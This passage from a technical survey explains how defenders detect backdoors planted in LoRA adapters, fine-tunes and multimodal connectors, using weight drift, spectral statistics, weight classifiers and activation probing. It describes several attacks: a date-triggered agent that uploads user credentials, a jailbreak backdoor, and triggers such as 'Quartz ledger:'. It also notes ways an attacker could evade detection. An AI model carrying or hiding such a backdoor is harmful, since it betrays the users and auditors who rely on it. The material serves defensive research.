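Connectors with a hidden layer have a similar ambiguity. They compute $W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, where $\phi$ is the activation function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that reordering the hidden units leaves the output unchanged if each unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights move together. Shuffling all the units at random this way would lower the cosine between the old and new weight matrices to around 0 and raise the relative Frobenius change to about 1.4, without changing behaviour.

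With some activation functions, a unit's weights can also change size without affecting the network's output. If $\phi(kz) = k\,\phi(z)$ for every positive $k$, the unit's incoming weights and bias can be multiplied by a positive number and its outgoing weights divided by the same number. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has this property. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that sigmoid and tanh do not, whereas reordering works with any activation function. LLaVA-1.5's projector uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, so its units can be reordered but not exactly rescaled. A purely linear connector has no hidden units to reorder or rescale.

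Query-based connectors contain attention layers, which have their own redundancies. Attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so many different pairs give the same scores. *Interfaces and Modules* also points out that the bias added to the keys can take any value without changing the layer's output.

Ordinary fine-tuning generally keeps hidden units in the same order as in the parent model. Reordering is more likely to mislead an auditor when the reference is a separately trained connector, or when software has rearranged the weights in the auditor's copy. Matching each unit to its closest counterpart before subtracting the weights removes much of the false difference that reordering causes.

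Quantisation is a more common problem. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents that use software tools, notes that people quickly repackage newly released models in quantised form and that many local users run those versions. A rough calculation, assuming that the weights follow a bell curve, shows how much drift this adds. If the software rounds each block of 32 weights to about 16 evenly spaced levels that span the block's largest weight, the rounding errors amount to 9% or 10% of the weights' norm. That is more than the drift of the image-poisoned connector and around 100 times that of Khilar's clean fine-tunes. Eight-bit rounding adds about 0.5%. Even converting 32-bit weights to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, moves them by roughly 0.15%, more than Khilar's clean training did.

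An auditor who has only a quantised copy should quantise the reference and the clean fine-tunes the same way before measuring drift. Drift much smaller than the rounding error may still be impossible to detect.

### Setting a threshold from clean fine-tunes

"Movement alone means nothing", as Pallakonda and colleagues put it, so the defender ranks the suspect's drift among those of clean fine-tunes:

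1. Fine-tune the parent $n$ times on trusted data, varying the random seed, the data and the training settings over the range an honest publisher might have used.
2. Choose one drift measure and calculate it for each clean fine-tune, giving $T_1, \dots, T_n$.
3. Calculate the same measure, $T$, for the suspect component.
4. Count how many clean fine-tunes drifted at least as far as the suspect, and compute

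$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : T_i \geq T\}}{n + 1}$$

If the suspect were another clean fine-tune of the same kind, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all $n+1$ components by drift. The $p$-value is the chance that it would then rank at least as high as it did. With 22 clean fine-tunes, the smallest possible $p$-value is 1/23, or about 4%, which the suspect gets only if it drifted further than all of them. Second place gives 2/23, or about 9%. A $p$-value of 1% requires 99 clean fine-tunes.

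A 4% false positive rate may be acceptable for one component, but a platform screening the roughly 200 new Qwen derivatives that appear each day would wrongly flag eight or nine clean ones daily. Checking layers separately adds more false alarms. If a defender tested ten independent layers and flagged a component whenever any of them ranked first among 23, a clean component would be flagged 36% of the time. The defender can avoid this by putting the layers' values on a common scale, taking the largest, and doing the same for every clean fine-tune before ranking. Khilar uses this method to combine results from different parts of a model.

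The clean fine-tunes must also start from the same base model as the one under audit. Khilar compared the size of each clean model's weight changes with the median for its group. The ratios ranged from 0.96 to 1.05 for SmolLM2, from 0.85 to 1.20 for GPT-2 and from 0.60 to 1.27 for Qwen2.5. A rule that flagged anything more than 20% above the median would have flagged a clean Qwen2.5 model, but on SmolLM2 it would have missed changes well above the clean range.

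Pallakonda and colleagues tried this kind of audit on a real backdoor. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models so that, once the system date reached 2026, the agent uploaded the user's credentials alongside its normal work. For each, they also trained a benign model with the same recipe and conversations, minus the poisoned copies. They measured drift with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers. They compared each weight matrix with its counterpart in the base model and kept the highest value.

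| Model | Benign fine-tune | Backdoored fine-tune | Ratio | Ratio at equal training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The backdoored models drifted further than benign models of the same size in every matrix measured. But the benign 8B model drifted about four times as far as the backdoored 4B model, so no single drift threshold would work for both sizes. The final column matters because the backdoored models had about twice as many examples and trained for twice as long. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest flagging a ratio above 1.3, but the 8B model's ratio at equal steps is below that.

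They also had only one benign run for each size, which they acknowledge is too few to show how much benign runs vary. With only one benign run, the ranking method can't give a $p$-value below 1/2. The backdoored models also had an extra behaviour to learn, so a benign model that had learned an extra harmless behaviour might have drifted as far.

The ranking is only valid if the defender's training resembles the publisher's. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that a model card can misstate the training recipe, but they didn't test how large a mismatch their audit could tolerate. Khilar tested the effect of a mismatch on a statistic that measures how strongly $\Delta W$ acts on each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The threshold was the highest score among a held-out set of clean models. Two of six other clean models exceeded it, by 5% and 6%, and both had been trained at a quarter of the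 usual learning rate.

Khilar fixed this by rescaling every model's weight changes to the median size in clean fine-tunes before computing the score. None of the six clean models then exceeded the threshold, and the test still flagged every backdoored model in the run. Rescaling removes the overall size of the change, which is all that drift measures, so the pattern of the weight changes must have distinguished the backdoored models.

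## What pattern the weight change has

The size of a weight change depends heavily on the learning rate and the length of training. Its pattern depends more on what the training examples share. Poisoned examples share an unusual amount because each one pairs the trigger with the target output.

For a single training example, the update to a weight matrix is the product of two vectors: the input that reached the matrix, $h_i$, and the error at its output, $\delta_i$. *TokenScanner* (2026), which searches for backdoors in LoRA adapters for image generators, splits the input for a poisoned example into a part that the trigger always contributes, $\bar{h}_t$, and a remainder, $\epsilon_i$, that varies with the rest of the prompt. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the updates from $n$ poisoned examples add up to roughly

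$$\Delta W \approx -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i \,(\bar{h}_t + \epsilon_i)^\top$$

The remainders partly cancel, while the trigger's contribution accumulates. If the target output is always the same, the errors are also similar, and the sum approaches a rank-one matrix, which maps a single input direction to a single output direction. Clean examples usually vary more in both inputs and outputs, so the change they cause should involve more directions.

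A backdoor can work without dominating the weight change, however. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) expresses a model's preference for the correct answer over the attacker's as a margin,

$$M(x) = \langle c,\; W_0 x + s\,\Delta W x \rangle$$

where $c$ is 1 for the correct answer, $-1$ for the attacker's and 0 for all others, and $s$ is a scaling factor. Suppose $\Delta W$ has singular values $\sigma_j$, with input directions $v_j$ and output directions $u_j$. Its contribution to the margin is then

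$$s \sum_j \sigma_j \,\langle c, u_j \rangle \,\langle v_j, x \rangle$$

Even a modest singular value can change the model's answer if its input direction closely matches the trigger and its output direction closely matches the target. A test for one dominant singular value would miss such a backdoor.

### Five statistics for each attention matrix

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector that looks for concentrated changes in LoRA adapters. It reads the adapter's changes to four matrices in one attention layer, the query, key, value and output projections, and never runs the model. It works as follows:

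1. For each projection, factor the two adapter matrices as $B = Q_B R_B$ and $A^\top = Q_A R_A$. The columns of $Q_B$ and $Q_A$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and $R_B$ and $R_A$ have only $r$ rows and $r$ columns.
2. Compute the core matrix $M = R_B R_A^\top$. Since $BA = Q_B M Q_A^\top$, and the $Q$ matrices don't stretch anything, $M$ has the same nonzero singular values as the full weight change. For a rank-16 adapter, $M$ is a 16-by-16 matrix, however large the model is.
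3. Calculate the five statistics in the table below.
4. Join the results for the four projections into a list of 20 numbers, and put each number on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation in a calibration set of labelled adapters.
5. Multiply each number by a learned coefficient, add the results and a constant, and convert the total into a score between 0 and 1. This is logistic regression, which learns the coefficients from the labelled adapters.
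6. Flag the adapter if its score reaches a threshold.

| Statistic | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | $\sigma_1$ | A strong effect in one direction |
| Frobenius norm | $\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$ | A large change overall |
| Top share | $E = \sigma_1 / \sum_j \sigma_j$ | Concentration in one direction |
| Spectral entropy | $H = -\sum_j \pi_j \ln \pi_j$, with $\pi_j = \sigma_j / \sum_t \sigma_t$ | An even spread over many directions |
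| Kurtosis | Computed from the entries of $\Delta W$ | A few entries much larger than the rest |

Suppose one rank-4 change has singular values of 3, 3, 2 and 2, and another has 7, 1, 1 and 1. Both sets add up to 10, so the top share is 0.30 for the even set and 0.70 for the concentrated one. Their entropies are about 1.37 and 0.94, and the maximum for four singular values is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

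The concentrated change also has a larger Frobenius norm, 7.2 compared with 5.1. If the publisher scaled the change down until the norms matched, its top share and entropy would stay at 0.70 and 0.94. Kurtosis doesn't depend on scale either, so three of the five statistics measure only the pattern.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues hold back a fifth of the calibration set from training and use it to choose the threshold. If every poisoned adapter in this fifth scores above every clean one, they place the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned score. Otherwise they choose the threshold that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

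### A perfect score on 100 adapters

They tested the detector on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. The calibration set for each model contained 400 clean adapters (50 from each of eight public datasets) and 100 poisoned ones. The trigger was the rare token "cf" in half of the poisoned adapters and the phrase "Important update:" in the other half. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of these adapters' training data. A separate test set for each model had 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters.

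The detector classified all 100 test adapters correctly in each family. With only 50 clean adapters, though, this result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 5.8% at 95% confidence. A detector with that rate would get through 50 clean adapters without a false alarm about one time in twenty:

$$(1 - 0.058)^{50} \approx 0.05$$

To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, a tester would need to run the detector on 299 clean adapters and get no false alarms. The same calculation applies to missed backdoors, so the detector could also miss up to 5.8% of backdoored adapters like those in the test.

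Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested each statistic alone on the calibration adapters and measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen poisoned adapter above a randomly chosen clean one. AUC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The table shows averages over the four projections.

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.639 | 0.651 | 0.619 |
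| Frobenius norm | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.570 |
| Top share | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Entropy | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.823 |
| Kurtosis | 0.831 | 0.979 | 0.786 |

The two measures of size were the weakest in every family, which supports looking at pattern. But *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a collection of adapters in which simple norms separated the two groups perfectly.

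No single statistic was best for all three models. Poisoned adapters could also score higher than clean ones on a statistic in one model and lower in another, so the AUC calculation counted a difference in either direction as informative. A general rule such as "flag any adapter with a high top share" would therefore be unreliable, and the detector has to learn from labelled examples whether high or low values of each statistic indicate poisoning.

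The most useful projections also differed by model. The detector relied most on the value projection for Qwen, on the query, output and key projections for Llama, and mainly on query and value for Gemma. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared the statistics of 2,104 adapters, the average cosine similarity was 0.322 between adapters for the same model and −0.154 between adapters for different models. Across models, adapters of the same type (both clean or both poisoned) were somewhat more alike than adapters of different types, but the base model mattered more. A defender therefore has to calibrate a separate detector for each model family, which means obtaining or making several hundred labelled adapters.

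How well the two groups separated also depended on which layer the adapters modified. A combined measure of separation, scaled from 0 to 1 over the settings tried, was 0.79 at layer 21, the layer used in the main experiments, and 0.74 at layer 27, but only 0.27 at layer 3 and 0.07 at layer 9. Changing the rank at layer 21 had a smaller effect, with scores of 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32.

### Reading the target word

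The strongest direction in a weight change sometimes shows what the attacker wants the model to write. The poisoned adapters were meant to output the word "HACKED". For the Llama adapters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the largest singular direction of the change to the output projection, compared it with the vector for every token in the vocabulary, and listed the 20 closest matches. They then recorded how high a token from the "HACK" family ranked, using 21 if none appeared.

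| Adapters | Average rank of the target word |
|---|---|
| Clean | 21.0 |
| 1% of examples poisoned | 20.35 |
| 3% of examples poisoned | 9.59 |
| 5% of examples poisoned | 4.75 |

The word was often near the top of the list at 5% but usually missing at 1%, even though the full set of statistics had separated poisoned adapters from clean ones. An auditor also has to recognise the target as suspicious. "HACKED" is easy to spot, but the name of a company or common programming function might look like part of the adapter's legitimate task.

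### Classifiers trained on the weights themselves

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) rearranges an adapter's weights into a standard format and trains a classifier directly on them, rather than on summary statistics, which discard most of the information in the adapter. The paper was presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025.

They trained and tested on PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters that they made and released. It covers sentiment and news classification, question answering and instruction following, and five ways of training adapters, including LoRA. The triggers vary more than those in the three-family test. Besides inserted words and sentences, they include sentence structures and writing styles, which have no fixed token for a scanner to find.

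The classifier achieved 99% accuracy on adapters for classification tasks and 100% on adapters for text generation, with an AUC of 1.0 on both. It also detected backdoors when the kind of attack, adapter method or rank was missing from its training data. This is stronger evidence of generalisation than a test with familiar triggers, but it doesn't cover base models the classifier wasn't trained on. Sun and colleagues found similarly high accuracy for adapters on vision and multimodal models.

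They also tried to repair backdoored adapters. The most effective method was fine-mixing, which blends the suspect weights with clean ones before further training. It reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 7.2%, with 96.12% accuracy on clean inputs. A defender who wants to keep an adapter that the classifier flagged could try this, but a 7.2% success rate is still high if the target output is harmful.

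Weight classifiers of this kind predate the work on adapters. Khilar cites Huster and colleagues, who subtracted a reference model's weights and trained a linear classifier on the differences. The classifier multiplies each difference by a coefficient and adds up the results. Subtraction matters most when the models have different parents. If they all share one parent, subtraction shifts every example by the same amount, and the classifier's constant term can absorb the shift. Huster and colleagues cautioned that a model with spare capacity may hide a backdoor well enough to defeat weight analysis.

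*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, describes a two-stage approach for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment.

### Finding the trigger without poisoned examples

A classifier labels a component as poisoned or clean without giving a reason. It also needs a collection of poisoned components, which an auditor may not have. Khilar's method needs only clean fine-tunes, and it returns one token that is likely to belong to the trigger. The auditor can then test phrases containing that token.

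The method measures how strongly the weight change acts on each token in the vocabulary, without running the suspect. A token's vector changes as it passes through the model, so the auditor first needs to estimate the vector that reaches each layer. The auditor runs the trusted parent on five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year", each followed by token $k$, and averages the token's vectors that reach layer $l$ to get $x_l[k]$. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect with the same parent.

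At a site with $m$ matrices, token $k$ has the raw score

$$q(k) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert \Delta W_i \, x_l[k] \rVert$$

A site is a group of matrices that receive the same input. In each layer, the query, key and value matrices form one site, and the input matrices of the feed-forward network form another. Here, $\Delta W_i$ is the difference between the suspect's $i$-th matrix and the matching one in a clean fine-tune of the same parent.

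By themselves, these scores are nearly useless. For two unrelated clean fine-tunes, Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the tokens' scores. The parent's own structure causes some tokens to respond strongly to almost any fine-tuning. The auditor therefore needs at least five more clean fine-tunes, calculates the same score for the difference between every two of them, and computes

$$z(k) = \frac{q(k) - \bar{q}(k)}{d(k)}$$

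where $\bar{q}(k)$ and $d(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's raw score among the clean pairs. In a comparison on three backdoors, the standardised score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did. The clean fine-tunes didn't have to be for the same task as the suspect.

Finally, the method takes each token's highest $z$ at any site in the early layers and returns the top-ranked token made of at least three letters. One test backdoor used the trigger "Quartz ledger:", which made the model agree with a wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The training data also included decoys such as "Quartz tally:", after which the model still answered correctly, so a method that only detected unusual opening phrases could have returned the wrong word.

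Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before testing it on new backdoors. It returned a token from the trigger in all eight runs on SmolLM2-360M and all six on GPT-2-medium. These 14 runs used only six different trigger phrases, so they provide less evidence than 14 unrelated triggers would. The method also succeeded in all six runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because that model had learned the underlying task poorly.

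The same scores can also be used to decide whether a model is backdoored. The threshold was the highest score among held-out clean models. Backdoored models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold on SmolLM2, 1.96 to 6.95 times on GPT-2, and 1.34 to 4.52 times on Qwen. The narrow margin on Qwen is especially uncertain because that threshold came from a single clean model.

A high score shows that training affected a token unusually, but the weights that reveal the trigger may not be the ones that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%. In another model, the method found the trigger even though the backdoor had stopped working. An auditor therefore needs to confirm the backdoor by running the model in isolation. Resetting the weights that revealed the trigger isn't enough to remove the backdoor, but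 a targeted edit built from the recovered token did remove it.

Khilar tested full fine-tunes, not LoRA adapters. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, much more than the 1% at which "HACKED" became hard to see in the Llama adapters. The method's filter would also miss a trigger made of digits or very short words. An attacker who includes the statistic in the training objective can keep the trigger from ranking first without weakening the backdoor.

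In these models, the signal was in layers 0 to 8, but the spectral statistics worked best at layers 21 and 27. Khilar attributes the difference to how the models were trained. The two methods also look for different things, because the vocabulary scan measures the response to the trigger, while the largest direction of an output projection can reveal the target. Scanning more layers isn't an easy solution. The highest score from a clean fine-tune varied by a factor of 16 between sites, from 0.9 to 14.7, so a noisy site can score higher than the site containing the trigger.

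Fine-tuning sometimes changes the table of token vectors as well, and the auditor can then inspect that table directly. Khilar cites work on the language model BERT that divided how far each token's vector moved by the logarithm of the token's frequency. Trigger words scored about 0.44, while ordinary words scored below 0.1. *TokenScanner* applies the same idea to image-generator adapters that modify the text encoder, where the trigger's vector should move further than those of unrelated words.

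### What the labelled sets leave out

In the three-family test, the poisoned test adapters had the same two kinds of trigger and the same range of poisoning rates as the calibration set. The clean ones were trained on four of the eight calibration datasets, with different random seeds. A perfect score under these conditions shows that the detector recognises new runs of familiar training recipes, but it is weaker evidence about an adapter that somebody trained on private data with unknown settings. The 5.8% bound likewise applies only to clean adapters like the 50 in the test.

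Simple, benign tasks are the most likely source of false alarms. An adapter that adds a fixed legal notice whenever a customer mentions a product also learns to connect one input with one output, so its accumulated updates could look much like a backdoor's. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues included 50 sentiment classifiers, which have very simple outputs, in each calibration set but none in the test set, so the published false positive rate doesn't cover them.

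Classifiers can also learn accidental differences between the two groups. Pallakonda and colleagues, for example, trained their backdoored models for twice as long as the benign ones, and a classifier given many such pairs might learn to detect long training rather than backdoors. Matching the groups on training steps, learning rate and amount of data reduces this risk, as does testing on clean adapters from people who didn't help build the detector.

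Merging adapters can make a backdoor harder to detect from the top share. Suppose someone adds the two rank-4 changes from the earlier example, and their directions are all perpendicular to one another. The merged change has singular values of 7, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, so its top share is 0.35, compared with 0.70 for the concentrated change alone and 0.30 for the even one. That looks almost normal, even though the backdoor's part of the change is fully intact. A platform should therefore scan adapters before merging them and keep the individual files for later checks.

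The spectral detector also covers only part of a typical adapter. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* studied adapters that modify seven matrices in each of 28 layers, 196 matrices in total. A detector that reads the attention projections of one layer would examine four of them. A defender could calculate the statistics for all 196, but that would produce 980 numbers per adapter, and the defender would need more labelled examples or a more restricted classifier to avoid fitting noise.

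It isn't clear how well any of these methods work on larger models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested models with two to three billion parameters, and Khilar tested models with half a billion or fewer. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with seven billion. Its thresholds didn't transfer either. The TrojAI programme concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models and when reference sets are available.

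### From adapters to connectors

The argument about shared inputs should apply to Wang and colleagues' poisoned connectors, since the poisoned examples used to train each one were all variants of a single item. But their training also penalised movement away from the clean weights, and their published drift figures don't show how concentrated the change was. *ProjLens* examined other backdoored projectors and found no dominant singular value, which is discouraging for a simple spectral test.

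A defender could still calculate the five statistics for a connector, but the values wouldn't be comparable with those for an adapter. The entropy of a rank-16 adapter can't exceed $\ln 16$, or about 2.77. Full fine-tuning can change all the singular directions of a connector matrix, so if there are 1,024 of them, the limit is about 6.93. Projection connectors also have no query, key, value and output matrices, so a classifier trained on those four would have no input.

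The vocabulary scan has a different problem. A connector's inputs are continuous features, so there is no complete list to rank. A defender could instead use features from a large collection of trusted images and recordings, and look for any that the weight change affects unusually strongly. But ordinary inputs may be too far from the poisoned region for this to work, as Wang and colleagues' similarity measurements suggest.

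In principle, an auditor can look for the backdoor's target text by comparing a connector's output directions with the language model's word vectors, since visual tokens have the same dimension as those vectors. But the language model processes visual tokens through many layers before writing, so a vector that leads to the sentence "This is a backdoor" may not resemble the vectors for any of its words.

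Testing these ideas properly would require connectors labelled as clean or poisoned. Training 500 connectors from scratch, the way the PandaGPT team trained theirs, would take about 28,000 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning an existing connector on 500 examples, the number Wang and colleagues used for each poisoned connector, takes far less computing power. A defender who has the parent could therefore build a calibration set of clean and deliberately poisoned connectors with a reasonable amount of computing, and measure the error rates directly.

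## Running both copies on clean inputs

A defender who has the parent can also use clean-set probing, which compares how the two copies process the same trigger-free inputs. The defender doesn't need to collect poisoned components or guess what the trigger is.

The method can work because a network uses the same weights for every input. A connector matrix that produces new outputs for triggered images also processes ordinary photographs, so training it on the backdoor usually shifts its outputs for those photographs slightly too. The shift may be too small to change the model's text but still easy to measure inside the model. The comparison also ignores weight differences that have no effect, such as reordered hidden units.

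### The procedure

For a connector, an auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a varied set of inputs that the publisher is unlikely to have trained on.
2. Run each input $x$ through the encoder $g$ once, and pass the resulting features through both connectors.
3. Subtract the reference connector's output from the audited connector's:

$$D(x) = f_{\text{aud}}(g(x)) - f_{\text{ref}}(g(x))$$

4. Measure the size of $D(x)$ relative to the reference output, and note the largest values as well as the average.
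5. Factor the difference by singular value decomposition, $D(x) = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$.
6. Compare the leading direction, $v_1$, between inputs, using cosine similarity.
7. Multiply $v_1$ by the language model's matrix of word vectors, and list the tokens with the highest scores.
8. Repeat all this for several clean fine-tunes of the parent, and see where the audited copy ranks among them.

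$D(x)$ has one row for each visual token and one column for each dimension of the language model's word vectors. The tokens moved most along the direction $v_1$, and each entry of $\sigma_1 u_1$ is the distance one token moved along it. Suppose an image has three tokens, which move by (3, 0.1), (1, 0) and (2, −0.1). Then $v_1$ is almost exactly (1, 0), and the distances are about 3, 1 and 2.

Many statistical packages subtract the average from the data before factoring it. The auditor should turn this off, because it would remove any shift that all the tokens share. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, since negating both $u_1$ and $v_1$ leaves their product unchanged. The auditor can choose the sign that makes the average entry of $u_1$ positive, or read the token list for both signs.

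An adapter changes the language model internally, so the auditor runs both copies on the same text and compares their activations at a chosen layer. The remaining steps are similar.

### Four backdoors in one projector

*ProjLens* (April 2026) is the closest published example of this procedure on a connector. It planted four backdoors in the two-layer projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the encoder and language model frozen. The training data had about one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

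| Backdoor | Trigger | Target output |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Faint noise over the whole image | A polite refusal to follow the instruction |
| Added sentence | A small green patch | A normal caption, then "Bad model with backdoor injection." |
| False caption | A red prohibition sign | "A pink elephant flying in the sky." |
| Jailbreak | An oil-painting style | Compliance with a harmful request |

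The first search for signs of the backdoor, in the weights, mostly failed. The largest singular component of the weight change accounted for less than half of the change's squared norm for the jailbreak and about a fifth for the others. *ProjLens* calls this diffuse. A fifth is still far more than an even share in a matrix with thousands of directions, but a benign fine-tune might be just as concentrated.

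There were no "trigger neurons" either. For the refusal backdoor, the projector's hidden units activated with almost the same distribution of strength and frequency on clean and triggered images, so an auditor looking for a unit that activates only when the trigger is present would have found none.

Even so, a few components of the weight change accounted for much of the backdoor's effect. The next table shows scores with the backdoor active, before and after subtracting the one or two largest components from a single layer. Higher scores are better. The refusal row shows accuracy on questions about images, the two caption rows show CIDEr (a measure of overlap with human captions), and the jailbreak row shows the share of harmless responses.

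| Backdoor | Before | First layer, one removed | First layer, two removed | Second layer, one removed | Second layer, two removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 6.0% | 20.8% | 70.5% | 65.6% | 70.5% |
| Added sentence | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| False caption | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Jailbreak | about 29% | 86.9% | 81.1% | 37.9% | 52.2% |

Removing one or two components disabled most of the refusal and jailbreak backdoors. It did little against the backdoor that adds a sentence, and removing components from the second layer made that score worse. The layer that mattered also varied, so a defender has to test each layer separately, and can't confirm that the repair worked without some way to trigger the backdoor. Adding the three largest components from each layer to the clean projector reproduced the refusal backdoor with a 75.4% success rate, which supports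 the idea that these components cause the behaviour, although adding only the largest had no effect.

### A shift shared by clean and triggered images

The clearest sign was in the projector's outputs. *ProjLens* computed the output difference $D(x)$ for clean and triggered images and found singular values above 800, far larger than the rest. Unlike the weight change, the output differences had a clear leading direction.

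This direction was nearly the same for every image. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the leading directions of different images, as a percentage.

| Backdoor | Among clean images | Among triggered images | Between clean and triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90.8 | 95.0 | 92.4 |
| Added sentence | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| False caption | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Jailbreak | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 |

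Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity of 1% or 2%. An auditor with only clean photographs would have found almost the same direction as one who knew the trigger.

For the refusal backdoor, the words nearest to this direction included tokens from the target refusal. The tokens "I" and "m", which begin it ("I'm sorry"), were each among the prominent matches in 32% of cases. The most frequent top matches were "given", which occurs later in the refusal, and "nor", which doesn't occur in it. An auditor who didn't know the target might have suspected a refusal from this list, but could hardly have reconstructed the sentence.

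Clean and triggered images differed in how far their tokens moved. The distance each token moved had a correlation above 0.95 with the norm (length) of the feature vector that the encoder produced for that part of the image. *ProjLens* proposes that the trigger alters these norms, which changes how far some tokens move towards the target, and that this is enough to change the language model's response. An auditor could test this explanation on a suspect connector by scaling the features of clean images up and down and checking for unusual output.

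*ProjLens* also measured how probable the target output was when the image was clean. Its measure is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the target's $T$ tokens:

$$P = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

The typical token probability of the target sentence rose for all four backdoors, and for the refusal it went from 13.3% to 50.9%. At 50.9% per token, the chance of producing a whole 20-token sentence is about one in 730,000, so the figure does not mean that the model would refuse half of all clean requests. The formula also scores each word with the earlier words of the target already supplied, so a model that had memorised the sentence could score well even if it would almost never begin it. The rise is still easy to measure, even though the model's most likely response to a clean image stays normal.

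### Would an honest fine-tune do the same?

These comparisons are between the projector before and after backdoor training. The similarities and correlations all come from backdoored projectors, and there are no matching figures for a projector fine-tuned only on clean data. About ten in eleven training examples were clean, so much of the shared shift could have come from learning the ordinary task.

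There is a mathematical reason to take this possibility seriously. For a linear connector, a token with features $z$ moves by

$$\Delta W z + \Delta b = (\Delta W \bar{z} + \Delta b) + \Delta W (z - \bar{z})$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average feature vector and $\Delta b$ is the change in the bias, a constant that the connector adds to its output. The first part is the same for every token. If the average feature vector is large, or the bias has changed much, all the tokens will move in a similar direction, whatever the training was for. The size of $\Delta W z$ also doubles when $z$ doubles, so a correlation with the feature norm is unsurprising too. LLaVA-1.5's projector is not linear, but the same tendencies could appear in it.

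The words nearest to the direction are better evidence, because ordinary training on questions about photographs is unlikely to move every image towards "I'm". The rise in the target's probability is also evidence. However, a medical assistant with no backdoor could show both signs if it has learned to decline requests for a diagnosis.

Research on language models confirms that honest training can leave a shared shift whose content an auditor can read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their parents. Twenty had learned false facts, such as bad tips for baking cakes, from invented documents. Six had been trained on harmful advice, six had learned a word-guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The models had between 1 and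 32 billion parameters, and none had a triggered backdoor.

The team ran each pair of models on 10,000 passages of unrelated text and recorded the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. They averaged the difference at each position:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{parent}}(x_i)\right)$$

They then read $\bar{\delta}_j$ in three ways. The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to the vector. Patchscope inserts the vector into the model while it completes a prompt whose only task is to repeat a token, and records the model's next-token predictions. At each model's best position, between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic. The third method adds the vector to the model's activations as it answers ordinary questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum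 physicist, the cat-loving model began to write about coffee for cats.

The study tested whether these clues would help an auditor by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asking it to describe the training. In the table, an exchange is one prompt sent to both the parent and the fine-tuned copy.

| What the agent had | Identified the broad topic or type of training | Also identified more specific details |
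|---|---|---|
| Activation clues and five exchanges | 91% | 30% |
| Activation clues alone | 82% | 24% |
| Fifty exchanges, no activation clues | 39% | 1% |

The agent learned more from activations on unrelated text than from reading both copies' responses to 50 prompts it chose. Other language models assigned the grades, which Minder and colleagues acknowledge adds noise, though three different graders largely agreed.

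An auditor who can only find an older version of a component may still get a useful reading by using it as the reference. For false-fact models in two sizes, the team replaced the usual reference, the chat model they were fine-tuned from, with the version from before chat training. The agent did about as well, even though the difference then also included all of the chat training.

### When the training data is less narrow

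Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document concerns cakes, a model can lower its error by always favouring cake-related text. They tested this in three models by replacing the activation along the shared direction with the parent's value. Performance on the training documents got worse in all three. Performance on ordinary text improved in two, as overfitting would predict, and the result for the third was unclear.

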